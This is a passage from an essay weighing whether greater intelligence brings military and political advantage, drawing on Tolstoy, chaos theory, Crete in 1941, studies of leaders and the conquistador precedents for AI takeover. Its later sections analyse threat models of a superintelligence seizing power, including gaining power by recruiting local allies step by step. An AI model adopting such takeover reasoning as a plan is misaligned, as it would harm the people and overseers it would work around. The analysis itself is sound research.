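Leo Tolstoy, who had served as an artillery officer in the Crimean War, doubted that commanders control battles at all. His main example is Borodino, where Napoleon fought the Russians outside Moscow in September 1812. In *War and Peace*, Napoleon stands more than a mile from the village of Borodino and can see little but smoke. An aide reports that the French have taken a bridge and asks whether the troops should cross. Napoleon orders them to form up on the far side, but the Russians have already retaken the bridge and burned it.

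Tolstoy also goes through four orders that Napoleon wrote before the battle and argues that his army could not have carried out any of them. One order called for 102 guns to shell the Russian earthworks from positions that turned out to be out of range. The guns fired uselessly until the nearest commander disobeyed and moved them forward.

In the novel, the Russian commander, Kutuzov, understands all this, so he gives few orders and attends to the spirit of the army, which he believes decides battles. Another character, Prince Andrew, concludes that there can be no science of war and therefore no military genius. Tolstoy also anticipated the research on hindsight bias. He thought Napoleon's orders at Borodino were as good as usual, and that historians criticised them only because it was the first battle Napoleon had not won.

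Tolstoy was writing a novel, and his examples don't fully support his conclusion. The guns were out of range because someone had planned badly, and they became useful because an officer on the spot made a better decision. Kutuzov guides the spirit of his army as far as he can, which a worse commander might have failed to do. Borodino may show that a commander-in-chief had little control once the shooting started, but by then he had already made many of his decisions.

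The historian Dominic Lieven thinks those earlier decisions helped to defeat Napoleon. The New Republic's *Was Tolstoy Right?* quotes his view that Russia's leaders "out-thought" Napoleon. From 1810 they expected an invasion and realised that Napoleon would want to destroy their army in a few quick battles, so they planned to retreat deep into Russia, wear the French down and then counterattack.

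The leaders' intelligence was only part of the reason this plan succeeded. Russia also had space to retreat, and its leaders had excellent information. The Washington Times (2010) describes a flow of spies' reports on Napoleon's strategy for the coming campaign. Still, other leaders with the same space and reports might have fought at the border and lost.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Clausewitz and Tolstoy both describe small accidents with large effects. Chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, can quantify this. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits prediction in a way that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, illustrated this with a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces without slowing down among three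 round discs. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between the discs are *L* = 5 centimetres wide.

Suppose the ball's path is a small distance *d* to one side of where the player thinks it is. Because the disc is round, the ball hits a surface tilted at a slightly different angle, by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this error to 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is off course by at least

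2*L*/*R* × *d* = 5*d*.

Each collision therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 collisions the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², to about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the next disc in the middle might miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out predicting the ball's path much better than this.

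With a more ordinary uncertainty of a tenth of a millimetre, the player loses track of the ball after four collisions. Measuring its position to within the width of an atom would be a million times more precise, but would let the player track the ball for fewer than nine more collisions (log(1,000,000)/log(5) = 8.6).

In this example, the precision of the measurement limits the accuracy of the forecast. The geometry is easy, and anyone who can do it will get the same forecast from the same measurement. A genius could make a better forecast only by finding a way to measure the ball more precisely.

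Parts of war look like this. The outcome of a battle can depend on whether a message arrives before the enemy burns a bridge. Weather also affects armies, and Heninger and Johnson note that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that politics is even harder to predict than weather. Unlike the weather, governments react to what others do. However, nobody has shown that war is chaotic in the mathematical sense or knows how fast errors grow in it, so we can't assume that the factor of five from pinball applies to war.

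Supply is far more predictable. *Russia against Napoleon* (2010), a review of Lieven's book of the same name, cites his figure of 850 carts to carry one day's food and forage for an army of 120,000 men and 40,000 horses. Ten days' worth would need 8,500 carts, not counting food for the cart horses. A quartermaster who underestimates consumption by 10 percent will be about 10 percent short, and the error won't multiply by five every day. Factory production is similarly predictable. Brenner, who is sceptical about machines as strategic forecasters, accepts that AI is already very good at analysing supply chains and can help decide how to place limited forces against a possible attack.

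Averages can also be predictable when single events are not. A staff may have a good idea of how many of its trucks will break down next week without knowing which ones. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, and the first months of a new kind of war may be like that.

Good planning should therefore help more with feeding and equipping an army than with predicting how its battles will go. This gives the offsetting claim little support, because supplies built up before the war already count as resources.

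### Doing without a forecast

Heninger's critics pointed out that people are very good at real pinball. By one account, professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they get tired. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim at a ramp that brings it back. Heninger had described this technique himself, as a way of avoiding the chaotic parts of the machine. But he had also concluded that nobody can plan to do consistently well at something they can't predict, and professional pinball players seem to be counterexamples.

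Someone who can correct course needs to predict much less. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, a 1-millimetre error would grow to 5 millimetres, and the player would remove it before it reached 25. One critic argued that speed, good forecasts and strength can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts quickly enough can manage with poor forecasts and gentle pushes, which is how experimental fusion reactors hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

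Commanders can correct their plans during a battle, but how quickly they can do so depends heavily on equipment and organisation. At Borodino, riders on horseback carried the news to Napoleon. A dull general with good radios may correct his mistakes sooner than a brilliant one without any. Corrections also require spare troops, and the smaller army usually has fewer. The enemy is adjusting at the same time, and if he reacts faster, he can undo a clever move before it has much effect, even if he is less intelligent.

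Planners can also use what they control to reduce how much they need to forecast. A government that can't predict next decade's hurricanes can still limit the damage by ending subsidies for houses on the coast. The Russians in 1812 could not know how an early battle against Napoleon would end, so they avoided one for as long as they could. Surprise also leaves an attacker with much less to predict while it lasts. The strategist Edward Luttwak describes it as an interruption of the enemy's reactions, which are the main thing that makes war unpredictable.

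Another objection to the argument from chaos is that if it ruled out successful planning by a superintelligence, it would also rule out successful planning by humans, who regularly plan successfully. Greater intelligence would add little only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and nobody has shown that they have.

Even when a limit applies to both sides, one side can handle it better than the other. Clausewitz made this point about terrain, which is hard for both commanders to grasp. He wrote that the one who masters it by talent and practice "will have a great advantage on his side".

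These replies defend the modest claim against the argument about chaos, but they don't establish the offsetting claim, because none of them shows that the advantage is worth half an army. Seeing slightly further ahead than the enemy might be worth that much if it reveals where to attack, or almost nothing if the troops can't get there in time.

### Crete, 1941

If poor information is what holds commanders back, a commander with superb information should do very well. The military historian John Keegan tested this idea in *Intelligence in War* (2003), where "intelligence" means information, not mental ability. He concluded that such information can help, but that in combat "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge" (quoted in Warner's review of the book, also titled *Intelligence in War*). One of his cases is the German invasion of Crete, where the defenders knew most of the plan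 in advance.

Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and the British called the resulting information Ultra. Perlberg (1992), in *Intelligence Lessons Learned From the Battle for Crete May 1941*, describes the Ultra reports sent to Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealand general who commanded the defence of Crete. A report of 6 May said that parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, that aircraft would then land more troops, and that heavier units would follow by sea. On 19 May another report predicted that the attack would come the next day, and it did.

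According to Stubbs in *Indefensible?*, Freyberg had 42,547 men, though many had lost their heavy weapons in the retreat from Greece and some of the Greek soldiers had no weapons. The Germans planned to send about 750 glider troops, 10,000 parachutists and 5,000 men in transport aircraft. They believed, from bad information, that Crete was lightly defended.

The Germans suffered heavy losses on the first day. By the afternoon they had made only one significant gain, at Maleme, where a battalion under Leslie Andrew was defending the airfield. Andrew had lost contact with at least two of his four companies and with his brigade headquarters. Two neighbouring battalions, which had suffered few casualties, spent much of the day inactive. After dark Andrew pulled back, not knowing how the rest of the battle was going. The next day about 40 German transport aircraft landed some 650 fresh troops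 at Maleme. The defenders never recovered the airfield, and a week later the British decided to evacuate the island.

Stuart Milner-Barry, one of the codebreakers, called Crete "the greatest disappointment of the war" (historian Max Hastings, quoted in Milan 2016, *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete*). He and his colleagues had thought the attack was nearly certain to fail.

Some writers blame Freyberg's judgment. No army had ever captured an island from the air alone, and he kept many of his troops watching the coast for a landing by sea. Perlberg thinks the reports were clear enough that the airfields were the first objective, and quotes the verdict that Freyberg "got the message, but not the meaning". The Brenthurst Foundation's *The Art of War* is harsher and repeats a briefer's description of him as a "bear with little brain". If they are right, Freyberg had excellent information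 but wasn't intelligent enough to use it, and Crete supports the claim that clever commanders have an advantage.

Freyberg's defenders answer that he could not use what he knew. To protect Ultra, the British forbade commanders to act on it alone, and almost everything he knew about the German plan came from it. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought the rules were if anything stricter in 1941 than later (The Spectator, 1991). Freyberg also could not discuss the reports with his staff, and he had no trained intelligence officer.

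Stubbs's account weakens this defence. Freyberg's orders of 3 May drew heavily on Ultra, and he told Edward Puttick, who commanded the Maleme sector, to strengthen the defences around the airfield. Puttick's troops made no significant changes in the 17 days before the attack. When it came, only 620 of the 7,702 New Zealanders in the sector were in position for the airfield's immediate defence. So part of the failure was ordinary friction, in that a sensible order had little effect. Perlberg also repeats a saying that 100 more radios would have saved Crete. That is a guess, but radios would plausibly have helped Andrew more than a cleverer general at headquarters, who would still have been out of touch with him.

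### How much good information is worth

Crete doesn't support Keegan very well, because the defenders came close to winning. Perlberg calls their foreknowledge "nearly decisive". It let the defenders place poorly equipped troops where they could inflict heavy losses on some of Germany's best soldiers. Without it, the defenders would probably have lost sooner.

Keegan also argues that courage and tenacity mattered more than any advantage in information in the capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Luttwak (2004), in *A fight between spies and might*, replies that this is true only of head-on battles of attrition. At Stalingrad in 1942, the Germans did not know that the Soviets had enough spare troops for a large offensive. The Soviets knew where the German flanks were weak, broke through them and trapped about 200,000 men. Luttwak thinks that if the Germans had learned of the plan in time, they could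 have ambushed the attackers. He also writes that in the Atlantic, one destroyer with good information about German submarines could achieve more than a hundred destroyers without it.

That ratio is a figure of speech, and Luttwak's version of Stalingrad depends on the Germans having had enough troops for an ambush. He and Keegan disagree less than their tone suggests, since Luttwak accepts that an army needs fighting power to exploit what it knows, and Keegan accepts that knowledge helps. Keegan attacks the view that information is the key to victory, but Warner doubts that any working historian of the subject ever held it. Warner also points out that Keegan leaves out the information national leaders use to set policy, such as what the Tsar's spies learned in Paris.

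Good information can therefore make up for some lack of force, at least where there is room for surprise or manoeuvre. Intelligence can also help produce such information. The historian Raymond Carr describes the mathematicians at Bletchley Park as men of genius, and their work gave Freyberg the German plan two weeks before the attack. But they also needed the Germans to make errors, and many of these came from inexperienced air force radio operators. A clever attacker can similarly exploit a defender who fails to randomise properly.

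## Why political power depends on more than intelligence

The mathematicians at Bletchley Park found out when and where the Germans would land on Crete, but only Freyberg could order troops to Maleme airfield, and even his order to strengthen the airfield's defences had little effect. Premise 4 in the case for an advantage from intelligence is that other people carry out the actor's decisions. This premise matters most for political leaders, who do little in a war except decide and persuade. Unlike a general, who takes over soldiers who already obey orders, a politician first has to win power and then keep it.

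### Authority and trust

Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, which makes Stalin the most intelligent person ever. Someone asked whether that also made Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that this was a definition of power. Under that definition, the claim that intelligence brings power is circular.

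The other option is to define intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning, the kind physicists have. The claim is then substantive, but Patel thinks it is mostly false. The most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, and physicists don't run the world. Patel suspects that even height is more closely related to extreme power than abstract reasoning is.

Patel attributes power mainly to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and the government gives him authority. He doesn't need to be the best planner in the country. Patel thinks games such as Go mislead people about this because their designers wanted to reward only strategic reasoning. The same problem affects the evidence from chess and Stratego, because players don't need anyone's cooperation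 to move their pieces.

Even a dictator who rules by fear, as Stalin did, depends on cooperation, because he can't arrest thousands of people himself. He needs police officers who obey him, and each officer obeys partly because he expects the others to.

One reader replied that power can depend heavily on intelligence even if it also depends on charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another reader bet that ten more IQ points would have made Trump worse at winning power, because a candidate who pauses to think looks weak on television. That bet can't be tested, but a rough calculation supports the first reader. Suppose power and intelligence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which is much stronger than the 0.27 that psychologists found between intelligence and leadership. Someone at the one-in-a-million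 level of power would then have an IQ of about 136 on average, and nearly 9,000 people in a population of a million would have a higher one. The most powerful people would therefore seldom be the most intelligent, even if intelligence helped a great deal.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay accepted that power comes from cooperation but thought able minds could be very good at cooperating. People need each other because their abilities differ. A great physicist may be an idiot about society, and a president may not know what physics makes possible. The commenter imagined an AI with both kinds of understanding, running as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Such copies might not need to win one another's trust, but they would still need access to machines and money. The commenter partly conceded this by adding that someone would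 have to give them the opportunity. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

### Shared knowledge and other advantages

Katja Grace (2022) makes a related argument about how humans came to dominate other species in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of extinction.) She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, instant messages and other ways of coordinating with strangers.

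Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb. It took that long even though John von Neumann, a mathematician with a reputation for almost mythical intelligence, joined the project. She argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

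The comparison also applies to war. An average modern lieutenant with a radio and artillery could destroy Hannibal's army. But the radio and artillery are resources, so the lieutenant's victory wouldn't show that intelligence is useless when both sides have the same equipment. Alice might still do much better than her less intelligent neighbours.

Grace doubts that intelligence is an overwhelming advantage even within one society. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and she sees no reason to assume that a lead in intelligence eventually outweighs a lead in all of these. Suppose Charlotte is cleverer than David but has much less of everything else. She has to catch up with him, while he can use his wealth to get richer still.

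Charlotte might catch up with David if she invests better. If she starts with 20 units of wealth and earns 10 percent a year, and he starts with 100 and earns 5 percent, her wealth matches his after about 35 years. That gives David a long time to notice and respond. If he attacks in the first ten years, he still has more than three times her resources.

### Whether powerful people are unusually intelligent

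Grace offers some evidence that intelligence has only a modest effect on success. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Over a 40-year career, that adds up to between $240,000 and $740,000, which is useful but not enough to fund an army. She also points out that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

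Neither fact is strong evidence about power. Earnings depend on what people want as well as what they can do, and many clever people choose interesting work over well-paid work. Most Mensa members joined to meet each other rather than to gain power. A better test would be to study people who tried to win power and succeeded.

Grace says that elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) has unusually good data on this. Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, usually at 18, and the economists matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of who later ran for office. Most candidates took the test years before they entered politics, so political success could not have raised their scores.

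On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Average scores rose at every step from unsuccessful candidates to elected councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only part of politicians' higher scores. The gap between elected politicians and their own siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the general population.

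Members of parliament are slightly more intelligent than other men on average, but the difference is larger at the extremes. If their scores vary as much as other men's, about 12 percent of them score more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2 percent of all men, so very intelligent men would be roughly five times as common in parliament as outside it.

But Swedish doctors scored higher than members of parliament, and doctors have less political power. Academic social scientists also outscored mayors, but had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which psychologists judged in an interview. The psychologists saw each man's cognitive score beforehand and interviewed only those with at least average scores, so the two measures are not fully independent. The pattern is similar in business. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest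 in the company* reports that top executives score well above average, but that a large company often has more than a hundred employees who score higher than they do on the qualities people associate with managers.

Intelligence therefore seems to help people reach high office in a peaceful democracy, though many cleverer people never do. The Swedish data can't show whether it would help someone take power in a civil war. They also can't show that clever politicians won by outwitting their rivals, since party members may prefer candidates who seem competent.

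A common objection to all such evidence is that the cleverest and dullest people are nearly identical on a scale that also includes mice and superintelligences, so comparing people can't reveal how much intelligence matters. Grace replies that human performance varies widely. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst players, while the guesses she found for the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points.

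Those guesses differ too much to support a firm conclusion. If the gap below the human range is 400 points, the human range is five times as large, but if the gap is 2,800 points, the human range is smaller. Chess ratings also depend heavily on practice, so two equally intelligent people can be more than a thousand points apart. Grace shows that human skill can vary a lot, but doesn't show that human intelligence does.

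### Generals who fear their ruler

Even after winning power, a ruler depends on subordinates who know things the ruler doesn't. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) uses game theory to show how fear can stop those subordinates from using what they know. Kedziora and Stone wanted to explain why democracies win a larger share of their wars than autocracies do.

In their model, a war has two stages. At each stage, conditions favour either attack or defence, with equal probability, and only the general sees any signs of which. A competent general reads the signs correctly every time, while an incompetent one might as well toss a coin. Nobody knows which kind he is, including the general himself. If the chance that he is competent is *c*, the signs he sees are right with probability

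*c* + ½(1 − *c*).

If *c* is 60 percent, for example, he is right 80 percent of the time.

If the general defends, the front stays where it is. If he attacks, it may move forward or back. The ruler sees what the general did and what happened, but not the signs the general saw, and then decides whether to keep him for the second stage. The general cares about winning the war, keeping his command, and what will happen to him if he is dismissed.

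Invented numbers can illustrate how the punishment changes his choice. Suppose he values a victory at 10, a defeat at −10 and waiting at 0. An attack succeeds 80 percent of the time when his signs are good and 20 percent of the time when they are bad. A victory saves his command and a defeat ends it. Losing his command takes away another 5 if he can retire in comfort, and another 100 if the ruler has him shot.

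| Signs, and what happens if he waits | Removal means retirement | Removal means execution |
|---|---|---|
| Good signs, keeps command | Attack 5, wait 0: attacks | Attack −14, wait 0: waits |
| Good signs, loses command | Attack 5, wait −5: attacks | Attack −14, wait −100: attacks |
| Bad signs, keeps command | Attack −10, wait 0: waits | Attack −86, wait 0: waits |
| Bad signs, loses command | Attack −10, wait −5: waits | Attack −86, wait −100: attacks |

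A general always follows the signs if he can retire safely, but if he fears execution, he ignores them and does whatever is most likely to keep him alive.

A general can safely avoid battle only if the ruler thinks he is better than the available replacement. As long as he doesn't fight, the ruler learns nothing that would lower that opinion, so he becomes too cautious. If the ruler thinks the replacement is better, only a victory can save the general's command, so he attacks even when he expects to lose. This could make a losing streak worse, because an unlucky defeat lowers the ruler's opinion of the general, who then attacks against the odds to recover it and usually loses again.

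Appointing a cleverer general may not help. In the example, a frightened general who can safely wait attacks only when he is more than about 92 percent sure that the opportunity is good. The ruler gains nothing from the general's better judgment unless it makes him that sure.

Kedziora and Stone also found that generals who care only about their jobs can be easier to manage than patriotic ones. None of the careerists would risk an attack in the last stage, so the ruler loses nothing by replacing one with another. The ruler can therefore credibly threaten to randomly remove some generals who defend, and set the chance of removal just high enough that they attack when the signs are good.

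The evidence comes from the Second World War. After the attack on Moscow failed, Hitler removed the commanders of all three German army groups in the Soviet Union. He stripped General Erich Hoepner of his rank and pension, and the regime imprisoned another general, Hans von Sponeck, and later executed him. When the Soviets surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad in November 1942, Hitler ordered it to stay. Its commander, Friedrich Paulus, reportedly answered "I will obey" when his staff urged him to break out anyway. Churchill also dismissed generals, and Eisenhower threatened Patton with dismissal, but none of these generals had to fear for their lives.

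These cases fit the general idea better than they fit the model. Paulus was following a direct order, whereas the model's general makes his own choice. Kedziora and Stone present Archibald Wavell, Churchill's commander in the Middle East, as relying on his own judgment even at the risk of his job. But Wavell attacked in June 1941 after much pressure from Churchill, despite warning that his tanks were in poor condition. Churchill dismissed him when the attack failed.

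The German general Erwin Rommel is harder to explain. He took great risks in North Africa and disobeyed orders, and Hitler didn't punish him for it. Kedziora and Stone call him perhaps the most striking counterexample to their argument. They suggest Hitler was paying more attention to the Soviet front and thought very highly of Rommel. But in their model, a general should be most cautious when a harsh ruler thinks highly of him.

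The model also can't explain who won on the Eastern Front, because Stalin controlled his generals by threats too. A rival explanation for why democracies beat autocracies is that elected leaders only start wars they expect to win. Kedziora and Stone reply that democracies also win more often when someone else attacks them. That answers the objection, but democracies could have other advantages besides less frightened generals.

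Institutions can also limit the effect of a ruler's ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that parliaments may have shielded northern European states from the effects of inbred kings. But a strong parliament also reduces the benefit a country gets from a brilliant ruler.

### Rulers who died by chance

All of this assumes that it matters who rules. This is hard to test because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, so growth might improve under the next leader, whoever that is. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy.

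Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of those deaths had enough growth data before and after them to analyze. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth did not rise or fall on average, which makes sense because a new leader may be better or worse than the old one. But it changed by more than usual. The variance of the changes was 31 percent higher than ordinary ups and downs would produce. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the extra variance gives the size of a leader's effect. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year, so over five-year periods a difference of one standard deviation in leader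 quality is worth

6 × √(0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

This is a large effect. An economy that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16 percent larger.

Jones and Olken also moved the dates of the deaths back five or six years, and the unusual changes disappeared, as they should if the deaths caused them. The effect came from autocracies, where a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, and they detected no effect in democracies. It was strongest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. They also found no unusual changes in civil or foreign wars after leaders died, but wars are rare, so 57 deaths may be too few to reveal one.

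Assassination attempts offer another test, because small accidents often decide whether they succeed. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, using data on all world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Successful assassinations of autocrats led on average to lasting moves toward democracy. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts, so this study links the survival of individual leaders to war more directly than the growth study does.

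Neither study shows that more intelligent leaders do better. In the study of growth, "leader quality" means anything about a leader that affects growth, and nobody measured it separately. It could be honesty, health, political beliefs or intelligence. In Mozambique, Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land, and the economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year during his rule. After he died, Joaquim Chissano moved toward free markets and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4 percent. The two men clearly differed in policy, but that doesn't show which of them was more intelligent. The assassination study compares leaders who lived with leaders who died, and doesn't compare them by intelligence.

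Ottinger and Voigtländer cite a later study that comes somewhat closer. Timothy Besley and two colleagues extended the data on leaders back to 1875 and found that economic growth fell especially sharply when a country lost an educated leader by chance. But education also reflects family wealth and connections, and the study is still about growth rather than war.

It is also hard to tell which individual leaders made a difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated national leaders' individual contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Wartime leadership is probably even harder to assess, because growth is measured every year but many wartime leaders fight only one major war.

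## Whether a much larger gap in intelligence changes the answer

Everyone in these studies was human. Premise 5 is that the advantage keeps growing as the gap in intelligence widens, and the decisive claim depends on this being true for gaps far wider than any between two people. Nobody has observed a war across such a gap, so people argue from comparisons with animals, games and past conquests, and from what AI systems have done so far.

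### An army led by a dog

In an argument with Alexander Kruel over the word "intelligence", Scott Alexander wrote that if a human led one army and a dog led the other, the human would win every time. He was responding to Kruel's claim that very high IQ isn't associated with power. Kruel, he said, was thinking of tiny differences in intelligence, such as the one between a village idiot and Einstein.

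Alexander is obviously right about the dog, but it's less clear what follows. A dog can't give an order or understand that there is a war. Everyone who has ever commanded an army could do both, so the comparison is little evidence of how much more intelligence helps beyond that point. Alexander also let the human use what other humans had made, and the dog use what other dogs had made, so only the human has rifles. An unarmed man alone in a forest with a hostile pack of dogs would do much worse, even though the gap in intelligence would be the same.

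Kruel replied that humans are "Turing complete", meaning that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any calculation a computer can. He concluded that an AI might be faster and less biased than a person, but that the difference would not resemble the one between a person and a dog. Another participant pointed out that a difference in speed alone could be very large. A mind a billion times as fast as a human one would get through almost 32 years of thought every second. Speed matters in war because a general who would need ten thousand years to work out the enemy's plan by hand is no better off than one who can't work it out at all.

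Alexander also said that very high IQ does go with power if "very high" means five digits. IQ compares one person's result with other people's, at 15 points per standard deviation, so an IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, which no test could measure. The figure just stands for "as far above us as we are above dogs". It doesn't show that such a mind is possible or what it could do in a war.

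Grace doubts that intelligence decides who wins even between species, since elephants have not taken control of anything from gnats. But elephants have never tried to. A better example is the mosquito that carries malaria, which people have been trying to get rid of for more than a century. It survives because it breeds quickly and because there are limits to what people will do to eradicate it. This gives the weaker side in a war little reassurance, though, because mosquitoes have survived without having any say in what humans do.

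### Mistakes that the weaker side can't foresee

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe more exactly what a very large gap in intelligence would do. They call one player "efficient" relative to a second, within some domain, if the second can't predict any of the first player's mistakes. For example, when Magnus Carlsen makes a chess move that looks bad, an ordinary opponent checks the board for something they have missed.

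An agent can be efficient in this sense and still make mistakes. If very advanced aliens estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, their figure would be wrong, but nobody on Earth could tell whether it was too high or too low. The aliens would already have allowed for any mistake we could think of.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that only a large gap in intelligence stops the weaker side from recognising the stronger side's mistakes. Someone playing a moderately better opponent will usually lose, but will sometimes recognise a blunder. A very wide gap might therefore matter more than the human evidence suggests, because weaker sides in war often rely on foreseeing the enemy's mistakes. In 1812, for example, the Russians expected Napoleon to want a quick battle and planned around it. Plans like that would not work against an enemy whose mistakes nobody could foresee.

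Plans that don't depend on finding a flaw in the smarter side's play still work. The blogger titotal, given an extra queen, beat a chess engine by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. The smarter side's errors also still harm it, even when nobody could foresee them. A brilliant general who misjudges the depth of a river loses his guns in it.

The definition also applies to one domain at a time. An AI could be efficient relative to any human staff at planning air strikes and still make obvious mistakes about how the bombed population will react. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he points out that current AI combines impressive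 problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning, so a newly deployed military AGI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could find. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that they mean a much more capable system, although nobody can test claims about such a system yet.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) think that a country with the world's only superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals as completely as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

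*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines this precedent more closely. It uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century, in which small European forces beat much larger powers, to argue against the idea that an AI would need godlike technology to take over the world. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

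| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the enemy | The same | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |
| Disease | Smallpox before the final siege | Epidemic before he arrived | Not a factor |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | Some Inca generals | Crucial to his success |
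| Experience to draw on | Spain's conquest of the Canary Islands | Cortés's example | A century of Portuguese forts in Africa |

Kokotajlo thinks the weapons mattered but were not overwhelming. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards were also nearly annihilated several times. His critics give more importance to horses, since people who had never faced a cavalry charge had little idea how to stop one. The Incas may have learned how to do so. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he couldn't retake the capital.

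Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox had spread overland to the Incas before Pizarro arrived, killing the emperor and his heir and setting off a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without help from disease. He also argued that if disease reduced the empires' strength by 90 percent, Cortés and Pizarro would still have faced forces about a thousand times the size of their own, rather than ten thousand times. Barnett thought this arithmetic was misleading, because a country that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, and may have far less than a tenth of its former strength. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

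The order of events in Mexico partly supports each of them. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before the smallpox epidemic, so disease can't explain how he did it. But he took Tenochtitlan only after the epidemic. Afonso's victories show that Europeans could win without the help of disease, but he captured ports, which is a smaller feat than conquering an empire.

Local allies explain the most in Mexico. At the final assault in 1521, Cortés's army faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors and may have been as large as theirs, but only about 1,000 of his soldiers, or about 1 percent, were Spaniards. The rest were native allies. Cortés had spent two years recruiting people who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans. In his talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. This is a good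 reason to think that an AI would not need to start out stronger than the rest of the world combined.

The Spaniards don't seem to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo credits them with better strategic and diplomatic "cunning", but he attributes it to experience, because he thinks it would be too great a coincidence for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. The Spanish and Portuguese had conquered strangers before, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might give an AI the same benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. That's plausible, since an intelligent newcomer learns quickly, but the conquests don't show that intelligence can substitute for experience.

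His choice of cases is less of a problem than it looks. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be a similar conqueror from the same period, then searched and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. But he was searching for a success, and when someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar.

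### The gamble of 1940

Weisiger thinks AGI would give a country real military advantages, but that people easily overstate them. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. In the game of attacking north or south, for example, a perfect attacker still fails 56 percent of the time against a perfect defender.

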